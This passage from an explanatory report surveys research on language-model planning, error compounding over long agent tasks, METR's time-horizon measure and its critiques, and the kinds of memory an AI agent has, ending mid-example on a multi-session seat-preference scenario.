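A classical planner runs on one processor core and often finishes in seconds. DeepSeek-R1, one of the weaker models in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory. They estimate that the two differ in energy use by several orders of magnitude. A classical planner is therefore the better choice for a warehouse that solves the same kind of problem every minute. A language model makes more sense when the problem is described in English and nobody has written the PDDL.

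Classical planners can also give guarantees that language models can't. A sound planner never returns an invalid plan, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. A language model paired with a checker such as VAL is sound in practice, because the checker rejects invalid plans, but it still isn't guaranteed to find a plan when one exists.

The models' plans are not guaranteed to be the shortest either. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they consider classical planners to be far ahead when the plan must be the shortest. However, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study by Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), reports that Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some Blocksworld problems with over 100 goal blocks. On the same test, LAMA began to fail or return longer plans at around 25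 goal blocks. The planner A*, which guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes, failed on every problem in the study.

The test was kind to the model in two ways. The classical planners had only 60 seconds per problem, against 30 minutes in the other study. And the main problems were simple enough for a formula to give the answer. With at most one goal block in each tower, every block on top of a goal block costs two actions to clear away, and every goal block except the lowest costs two more to move into place. If T is the set of goal blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of b, the shortest plan has this length:

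C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1), summed over b in T

A solver that discovers this recipe needs no search, while a general-purpose planner does not have it built in. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, as in the Sussman anomaly, the recipe stopped working. Gemini still found valid plans for about 58 percent of the problems, the same as before, but the share for which it found a shortest plan fell from 21 to 10 percent, and its valid plans were about 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary. These figures also seem to conflict with the paper's description of the model as optimal whenever it succeeds.

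### Choosing one step at a time

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Corrêa and colleagues. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, they argue that step-by-step reasoning leads a model to take whichever action looks best at the moment, which fails on longer tasks because an early action that looks good can turn out badly.

The Sussman anomaly contains such a trap. Stacking B on C first achieves half the goal, while moving C to the table makes no visible progress. An agent that scores each move by the goals it completes will therefore stack B on C, leaving A under two blocks.

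For their experiments, Wang and colleagues used questions that an agent answers by walking through a graph of facts, say from a film to its director and from the director to a birthplace. Most questions took between one and four steps. Every graph contained a path to the right answer, and the agent could see all the available steps, so hidden information couldn't explain a failure. The models were two versions of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-4o, none of which writes long reasoning before it answers. With the model and the scoring held fixed, the researchers compared four ways of choosing a step:

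- Single step takes the action with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far.
- Lookahead follows each action two steps ahead before choosing.
- FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates longer paths, judges each as a whole and uses the results to revise its opinion of the first step. It takes one step and then plans again. Its tree search is a relative of AlphaZero's.

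They also marked a first step as a trap if it scored well immediately but led to a place where the answer was out of reach or much farther away. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions, one of the three question sets. The other columns combine all three.

| Method | Falls into the trap | Average step of first error | Recovers after an error | Correct answers |
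|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Most failures began at the first step. All the methods compared did equally well when the researchers forced the agent to begin correctly, and all failed when they forced it into the trap. Beam search fell into traps most often, because considering more options doesn't help when the scores used to rank them are misleading.

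The paper also proves that choosing actions by immediate score can be arbitrarily bad. If an agent scores action a above action b, we can construct a world where a leads nowhere and b leads, one step later, to a reward of M. The agent takes a and gets nothing, however large M is. Beam search that keeps B paths fails in the same way if the world contains B + 1 high-scoring dead ends. An agent that looks k steps ahead will miss a reward that is k + 1 steps away.

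All of this depends on the scores being misleading. If each action's score already reflected the best result that could follow from it, always choosing the highest-scoring action would be perfect play. So whether a model that picks one step at a time can plan depends on how well training has made its scores reflect later results.

Bhatia's small model for the 15 puzzle, described earlier, always plays the move to which it gives the highest probability, without looking ahead or using reasoning tokens. On 2,996 of 3,000 random boards, it made exactly the moves that the program that generated its training examples would have made. Training had raised the probability of moves that were part of a complete solution, so the probabilities contained a good deal of information about what would work later.

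The model's probabilities were useless on boards close to the solution, which were practically absent from its training. Given a solved board, the model made several moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. One step of lookahead, which means trying each legal move and checking whether it puts the tiles in order, would have solved the board that was one move from completion.

Wang and colleagues mostly tested different things from Corrêa and colleagues, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In the graph experiments, the researchers built the single-step agent to choose greedily, and the underlying models had no room to reason before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, could write up to 65,536 reasoning tokens before acting. It could try a sequence, notice that B was no longer clear and start again, which is lookahead in text. Bohnet and colleagues found signs of such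 simulation in Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning.

The two papers do conflict where Wang and colleagues say that better step-by-step reasoning can't produce coherent planning, even with reinforcement learning. Their own results give little support for that. On simulated household tasks, an agent with FLARE succeeded 77.8 percent of the time, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4 percent of the time. Without either, the success rate was 61.3 percent. Training seems to have helped nearly as much as explicit search.

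Reasoning tokens don't guarantee good lookahead, though. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models on the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three version of Bhatia's puzzle, without tools. The models often lost track of the board and tried impossible moves. Even when an outside program supplied the valid moves, they solved none of the puzzles, because they went in circles or chose moves that brought them no closer to the goal. The 8-puzzle has only 181,440 reachable positions, and a few lines of code can search them all. Any of the better models could write that code, so an agent with access to a computer wouldn't have the problem this test found in models working only in their own text.

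Newer models have improved on puzzles like these without mastering them. GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8 percent on the planning tasks in *MindTopo* (September 2026), a benchmark of puzzles about how things connect and enclose one another. On the easy planning tasks it scored 81.9 percent, while people scored 99.9 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten the classical planners on problems in PDDL, but that success didn't carry over to *MindTopo*'s planning tasks, where it averaged 4.2 percent. It also scored low on the benchmark's reasoning tasks, at 19.2 percent, so some of the trouble may lie in understanding the puzzles.

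### Impossible goals and live actions

Corrêa and colleagues scored a model only on the valid plans it found, but a good planner should also recognise when a goal is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable problems among the 50 in their test and allowed the models to answer "unsolvable". The models recognised an impossible goal in under 10 percent of attempts, though they almost never gave up on a problem that had a solution. The four models tested included older and smaller ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

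The same researchers compared planning in advance with planning while acting. In the offline version, a model read the description and wrote a complete plan. In the online version, it worked as an agent, with separate tools for inspecting and changing the current state. One impossible action ended the attempt. The best combination of model and method solved 78 percent of the solvable problems offline, but no combination solved more than 40 percent online.

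Acting should have been no harder than planning offline, because Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent with enough tool calls can always do at least as well as an offline planner. It can use its tools to read the whole task, write the same plan it would have written offline, and then carry it out. The budget allowed for this, and even for checking the state before every action of a shortest plan. But the agents mostly changed the state without checking it first, and most of their failed attempts ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold. More elaborate methods, in which the agent reflected on its past errors or a second model criticised its choices, did no better than a simple loop of reasoning and acting.

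## Completing long tasks without losing track

The failures of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' online agents suggest that planning and carrying out a plan are separate abilities, so a model may choose a good plan and still execute it badly. On a task of several hundred steps, an agent has to carry results forward, notice when something has gone wrong, and keep going until the work is finished.

### The arithmetic of small mistakes

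Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued in talks since 2023 that language models must fail at long tasks, however good they are at each step. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token carries a small risk of introducing an error. If the model can't correct its errors, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the answer's length. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

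The argument applies just as well to an agent's actions. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. Then n steps all succeed with probability

P(n) = pⁿ

and the chance of success falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Steps until success falls to half | Success after 100 steps | Success after 1,000 steps |
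|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% | 90% |

If errors are independent and any single error makes the task fail, an agent that gets 99% of steps right will finish a 100-step task little more than a third of the time, and a 1,000-step task almost never.

By the same formula, raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though the gain would hardly show up on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) argues that progress that looks slow on short questions can be fast when measured by the length of task a model can complete.

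### Mistakes that get repaired and mistakes that spread

LeCun's conclusion needs both of the formula's assumptions, and neither holds for current agents. Take first the idea that one failure ruins everything. A programmer makes mistakes all day and fixes most of them before anyone else sees the code. If an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors, the halfway point is roughly

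n ≈ 0.693 / (e × (1 − r))

If a model makes an error on 1 percent of steps and repairs 90 percent of those errors, one step in 1,000 leaves a permanent error. The model then has a 50 percent chance of completing about 693 steps without a permanent error, compared with 69 steps if it repaired none. Repairing 90 percent of errors therefore helps as much as avoiding 90 percent of them. Reasoning tokens let a model repair errors even within a single answer.

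The formula leaves out the extra steps that repairs take, and some errors cannot be repaired, such as deleting a backup before a data transfer has finished. An agent also has to find an error before it can fix it. A Lean checker finds every invalid step in a formal proof, but most work has no comparable checker.

The independence assumption fails too. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports how GPT-5 did on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If each run were a coin toss, all six would come out the same way on only one task in 32. So most of these failures came from something about the task that stopped the model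 every time, rather than from bad luck in a particular run, and another attempt wouldn't have helped. Longer tasks may be harder partly because they have more places where such an obstacle can occur.

Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At each turn, a model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Accuracy fell over many turns, even for models that were perfect on the first. The researchers then edited the record of a model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and this happened with larger models too. Models that wrote reasoning tokens before answering largely avoided this problem. GPT-5, the best model in the study, could carry out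 more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

The formula pⁿ therefore overestimates the chance of success for an agent that keeps building on its own mistakes, and underestimates it for one that checks its work.

Some failures come from losing an intermediate result. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand means computing 16 single-digit products and adding them in columns, carrying as needed. The fourth digit from the right depends on four of those products and on the carries from the three columns before it. In the 2025 paper *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere trained small models to write the answer without showing any work. After ordinary training, models with two to 12 layers got fewer than 1 percent of the answers right. Another model, trained on written-out work that the researchers gradually removed, got every answer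 right. They found that it stored partial products and retrieved them later. When they also trained an ordinary two-layer model to keep track of the running sum, it got 99 percent right.

Current assistants don't need to multiply this way, since they can write the partial products as reasoning tokens or run a program. But a long task poses the same problem on a larger scale. If step 200 needs a number from step 12, the number has to be in the context window or in a file, and the agent has to retrieve it.

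### Corridors, web pages and terminals

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of solution length. They reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The only solution is to keep walking in the same direction, pushing the box until it reaches the goal. The corridors were between five and 100 squares long and came in four orientations. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and GPT-oss 120B, all from 2025, tried each corridor eight times without tools. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the shortest solution move for move.

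Performance declined consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves. Each model handled shorter solutions fairly well, lost accuracy quickly as they got longer, and never succeeded past a certain length. Monti and colleagues suggest that this reflects a fundamental limit on planning ahead.

The corridor doesn't really test planning, though, because the player has nothing to decide. The model only has to get the number of moves right, and it gets no credit for writing 41 moves instead of 40. Monti and colleagues mention miscounting the map as a likely source of error. Their second experiment also suggests this. The model only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and a classical planner worked out the moves, but results improved only modestly. A planner can easily solve a corridor with one box, so most of the remaining failures probably came from the model's description. GPT-5 also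 wrote the valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, which is hard to reconcile with a limit anywhere near 25 moves. In that puzzle, every floor and passenger had a name, so the model didn't have to count identical blank squares.

Performance drops similarly on more realistic tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind FLARE, built a benchmark called HORIZON by lengthening ordinary agent tasks in controlled stages. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so an agent's mistakes don't make a task longer. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions. They lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as a permission check, or by joining several tasks together.

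Researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In the main comparison, between GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, success rates held steady or declined gently as tasks got longer, then fell abruptly to near zero. Success rates collapsed on web tasks that were only slightly longer and fell steeply from the start on robot tasks, but held up longer on database and operating-system tasks.

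Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to compounding errors, but a constant error rate doesn't produce a cliff, because the success rate falls fastest at the beginning. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chance of completing every step falls by almost ten percentage points over the first ten steps, but by only about five over steps 61 to 70. A cliff suggests that steps become riskier as a run goes on, which Sinha and colleagues found when models could see their own errors, or that the longer version of the task includes something the model can't do at all. Part of the effect may also come from how the benchmark is built, because lengthening a task by one stage can add several actions.

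The researchers also sorted the failures into seven categories, using a language model as the judge. On a sample of 40 failed runs, the judge agreed with a human annotator at a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Two human experts managed only 0.61 with each other, so the categories leave some room for interpretation. About 72.5 percent of failures fell into four categories that arise as the work goes along:

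- The agent missed a change in its environment.
- It misunderstood the instruction.
- It chose a bad subplan or action.
- It built on an earlier error.

For example, an agent working in a database might build an intermediate table without excluding deleted records. If every later analysis uses that table, every total will be too high, even though each later step is correct.

The other 27.5 percent came from false assumptions, information that had dropped out of the context window, and instructions that were still in the window but had no effect. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments data, and much later the agent proposes removing an index from the payments tables. Wang and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but that term usually means losing earlier abilities when training changes a model's weights, and no weights change here.

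They conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix these failures and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. That may be right, but results from two mid-range models from 2025 can't show whether a stronger model would have the same failures.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (July 2026) covers more models and much longer runs. It tested 17 models in the same harness, where they typed commands to complete tasks from nine domains. An average run took 239 turns, 89 minutes and 9.8 million tokens, and cost $10.80. That is about 41,000 tokens per turn, most of them presumably history that the harness resent each time. The benchmark gives partial credit for completed subtasks, so its scores show how far a failed run got.

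Many runs made real progress but ran out of time. In others, the agent stopped early, often because it had checked its work badly and believed it was finished. The loop in the shop example had the same weakness, and over hundreds of turns the model has many more chances to stop too soon.

Training on this kind of work seems to help. *T1* (2026), a September paper on training agents for terminal work, reports that its starting model had an average reward of 18.9 on the benchmark. Training on worked examples raised this to 23.6, and reinforcement learning raised it to 27.9, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model was among the strongest by the end of 2026, so these scores don't show the most that agents could do by then. The second version of the benchmark, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026), has agents reproduce experiments, repair scientific analysis pipelines or work out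 how an unknown artifact behaves. It tests the final result from end to end, so a run that only looks complete doesn't pass.

### METR's time horizon

Scores are hard to compare across these benchmarks. METR measures tasks by the time a human expert would need, a unit that works across tasks.

For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours. An agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With t for the human time, one can write the curve as

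P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is always shorter.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work by itself. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent can do everything a person can do in two hours, because METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with complete instructions and success criteria that a program can check. The human times come from people who were new to each task, whom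 METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would be faster.

Each task has to be a connected piece of work. METR wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the previous attempts can understand.

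Even so, the horizon doesn't measure only the ability to stay on track. A task may take a person eight hours because it has many steps or because one step is very hard, and the horizon doesn't distinguish between the two.

### From one hour to a work week

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of those results and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

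| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

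The intervals grew wide because METR was running out of tasks that the newest models couldn't do. It had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of them. The times for the rest were estimates. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Changing the tasks also changed the results. GPT-5's horizon rose 55 percent, from 2.3 hours on the old set of tasks to 3.6 hours on the new one.

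METR moved to longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR also added a few tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on these.

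In January, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, or a work week. By early March, Cotra already thought these forecasts were much too conservative.

The new doubling time is about 110 days, between the 131 days that *Time Horizon 1.1* found for models since 2023 and the 89 days it found for models since 2024, so it isn't a further acceleration. The horizon clearly grew faster in 2024–2026 than under the original seven-month trend. It is difficult to say whether growth is still speeding up, especially since most of the human times in the new set are again estimates.

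### Disputes over the measure

Critics have questioned the human times, the scale and the choice of tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in each human time. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's times were off by as much as people typically differ in how long they take, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes tasks that many people fail look shorter than they are. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

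METR expects an error in the other direction, because its testers lack the background knowledge of people who do such work every day and therefore take longer. Nobody has worked out how far the two errors cancel. The trend is more reliable, since an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the doubling time. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, which would affect the doubling time.

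Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption behind METR's curve that multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, and rises close to steadily elsewhere. A model can therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. This matters most for the early part of the trend. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so the models between them crossed the easy stretch, and some of their rapid growth may reflect the scale. Growth since then has been in the range where METR's assumption holds fairly well.

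A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most practical purposes. METR replies that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Since its 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. Even if they do, a company that needs 99 percent reliability still doesn't know how long a task it can hand over today.

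The biggest dispute is over how well the horizon reflects performance on ordinary work. In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the size of the gap from internal OpenAI and Google figures. At 80 percent success, Naam's horizon for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart for comparable models were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

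Those longer horizons are extrapolations from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, not METR measurements, and an error in the extrapolation would change the ratios. The 80 percent threshold also makes the comparison very sensitive to bad tasks. Some of what employees ask for is impossible or too vague for anyone to do well. If that were true of more than a fifth of requests, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 80 percent, however short the task. METR, by contrast, checks its tasks and removes confusing ones.

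Still, bad requests seem unlikely to account for a gap this large, and METR's results suggest that its tasks are easier than real work. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, they did much worse when METR judged the result as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of a work week on self-contained software tasks may have a horizon of only minutes on other work.

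## The kinds of memory an AI agent has

In METR's tasks, the agent can find everything it needs in the instructions or with a few commands, and its work on earlier tasks doesn't help it. Ordinary work depends much more on what happened before, which may be one reason models do worse at it. An agent can keep this information in four places, and each can fail in a different way.

### Four stores

The reasoning tokens that the provider or harness keeps from earlier requests are another form of memory, besides the weights, the context window and external memory. Users rarely see these tokens.

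| Store | How information gets in | How the model reads it | How long it lasts | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Automatically, in every calculation | As long as the developer keeps the model unchanged | Further training can damage it |
| Context window | The harness adds text, and so does the model as it writes | By attention, a comparison of each token with earlier ones | One request, unless the harness sends it again | The session ends, or compaction removes it |
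| Hidden reasoning | The model writes reasoning tokens | Like any other text in the window | From one request to a whole conversation, depending on the product | The provider or harness drops it |
| External memory | The model or the harness writes a note | The harness loads the note, or the model looks for it | Indefinitely | Someone deletes or overwrites it, or no search ever finds it |

Losing this hidden reasoning can undo useful work. Suppose an agent compares two database designs, finds that one would lose orders in a power cut, and reports only that it chose the other. If its reasoning is then lost, the agent may switch to the unsafe design when later asked to make the database faster. A later section reports how keeping this reasoning affected agents playing the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

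The reasoning text is different from the key-value cache, a set of numbers that the model calculates from each token and saves while it works. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, note that this cache disappears when an interaction ends. The model only needs time to calculate the same numbers again from the same text, but it can't recover reasoning text that nobody saved.

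Psychologists distinguish working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about now, from two kinds of long-term memory. Semantic memory holds general facts, such as the capital of France, and episodic memory holds events, such as a trip to Paris. The context window resembles working memory, the weights resemble semantic memory, and a log of past sessions resembles episodic memory.

The comparison with human memory has limits. A person can keep only a few items in mind at once, while a context window can hold several novels word for word. People also gradually turn experience into general knowledge without trying, as when someone who visits Paris often comes to know the city. A deployed agent's log does not change the model's weights unless a developer trains the model again. A familiar street may remind a person of an old conversation, but an agent gets an old note only if the harness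 supplies it or the model searches for it.

In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) objects to companies that market memory features as "being known", because a log doesn't forget, misremember and check as a friend does. A log that never forgets can also keep a fact after it has stopped being true.

### Stored facts that don't come out

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have learned the fact, or it may have failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research and the Technion in Israel, separated these cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

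To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the source text up to the point where the fact appears. The model then had eight attempts to complete the sentence and eight to answer a question about the fact. It passed if more than half of its gradable answers to either task were correct. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to pass four questions without the source text. Two were in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two were in reverse (who first played at the Boardwalk?).

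GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning tokens, the best models failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of them. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a name on the tip of your tongue.

Some of the gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success in two tasks but as known only after four out of four. The definitions can't easily explain the difference between famous and obscure facts, because both were tested the same way. The best models had stored obscure facts almost as often as famous ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points. Models also did worse on reverse questions, but had no extra trouble picking the right answer from a list. So the main conclusion seems sound for facts like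 these. The 95 percent storage rate may not hold for other facts, because developers tend to give Wikipedia a prominent place in training.

### What a million tokens cost

Attention makes it hard to keep enlarging the context window to hold everything, which could otherwise make up for weights that don't change and notes that can go missing. Each layer of a language model calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens and combines their values, giving more weight to the better matches. The key-value cache saves the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

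Take an illustrative model with 80 layers. Each layer has eight key-value heads, which are parallel sets of keys and values, and each key or value contains 128 numbers of two bytes. One token then takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. That is about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 328 gigabytes for a million tokens. If the model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, the weights need 140 gigabytes, so one full conversation takes more than twice as much memory as the model itself. The provider can share the weights among all its users, but each conversation needs its own cache.

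As the text gets longer, the amount of computation grows even faster than the memory needed. To read a million tokens, the model compares each token with all those before it, which makes about 500 billion pairs. Each layer makes several such sets of comparisons in parallel. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Developers have several ways to reduce the cost:

- **Sharing keys and values.** The illustrative model already does this. If it made 64 comparisons in parallel and each had its own keys and values, the cache would be eight times as large, or 2.6 terabytes.
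- **Using fewer bits.** Storing each number in one byte halves the cache to 164 gigabytes, with some loss of precision.
- **Limiting how far most layers look back.** If 20 layers covered the whole text and the other 60 covered only the last 4,000 tokens, the cache would shrink to about 83 gigabytes.
- **Sparse attention.** The model selects a small part of the stored text for each step and ignores the rest.

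*MSA* (2026) extends sparse attention to 100 million tokens. Storing that many would take about 33 terabytes in the illustrative model. On a question-answering test, its score fell only from 4.02 with 16,000 tokens of material to 3.67 with 100 million, while the score of the small model it builds on had collapsed by the time the material reached 512,000 tokens. But finding a passage that answers a question is one of the easier uses of memory, and this result doesn't show that the method can keep track of facts that change.

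Prices partly reflect these costs. In March 2026, according to Willison, OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens, and Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000. Anthropic charged its standard rate for the full million-token context window.

### Facts deep in a long input

A model that accepts a million tokens may still not use them well. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) recounts the best-known early result, in which Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models answered best when the relevant information was near the beginning or end of the input, and that accuracy fell by more than 30 percent when it was in the middle. In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

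Both problems persisted in 2026. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. All three did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the input, even though the inputs were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long. Jev's accuracy dropped to 80.4 percent in those cases. On another test, Jev's accuracy was 93.5 percent on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5 percent on inputs of around 20,000.

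At greater lengths, the result depends heavily on the task. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens and averaged each model's scores across lengths, giving longer inputs more weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85 on retrieval for lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but 50 when the range extended to a million. It still scored 98 over the full range on a task where it had to learn categories from labelled examples in the input, probably because many examples can teach the same category, while a retrieval question requires finding the one right passage.

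GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, but forgetting doesn't explain the whole drop. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), the model's context window held only 256,000 tokens. ATLAS cuts out the middle of any input that doesn't fit, so the model never received some of the text.

The retrieval test in ATLAS is a version of MRCR, which hides eight very similar items in a long conversation and asks the model for a particular one. In *Long Context Benchmarks*, which compares scores near a million tokens as of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5. In a later comparison by CodingFleet, a software vendor, GPT-5.5 scored 74 percent, twice its predecessor's score, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2, far below the version before it. Long-context retrieval can therefore improve quickly, but a newer model isn't always better at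 it. With a single hidden item, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and Gemini 3 scored 99, so the hard part is telling similar items apart.

Longer inputs also make models more likely to invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points of accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and that most of them made up more answers about people or things that weren't in the documents. *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building websites through conversation, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet could do better over many turns when the researchers cut its context window to 10,000 tokens. But the same test found that even models that handled long inputs fairly well forgot things, so fixing the effect of length wouldn't eliminate forgetting.

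### One preference over three sessions

The alternative is to keep most information outside the context window and bring in only what the current task needs. Companies already sell products that do this. Gaertner describes a tool Google introduced in March 2026 that lets people move their memories from other assistants into Gemini. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) reports that memory improved performance on Anthropic's internal agent evaluation by 39 percent.

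External memory works in several steps, and an error at any of them can produce the same wrong answer. 机器之心's *给AI装上记忆，它就真的记对了吗？* (2026) describes HaluMem, a benchmark designed to identify whether the error occurred in recording, updating or answering.

Suppose Marta books train trips through an assistant. In January, while booking a trip to Lyon, she says she likes window seats. In April, she says she now takes calls on the train and wants aisle seats going forward. In June, she hurts her knee and asks for extra legroom until the end of July. In September, she asks for another ticket to Lyon. The assistant should book an aisle seat.

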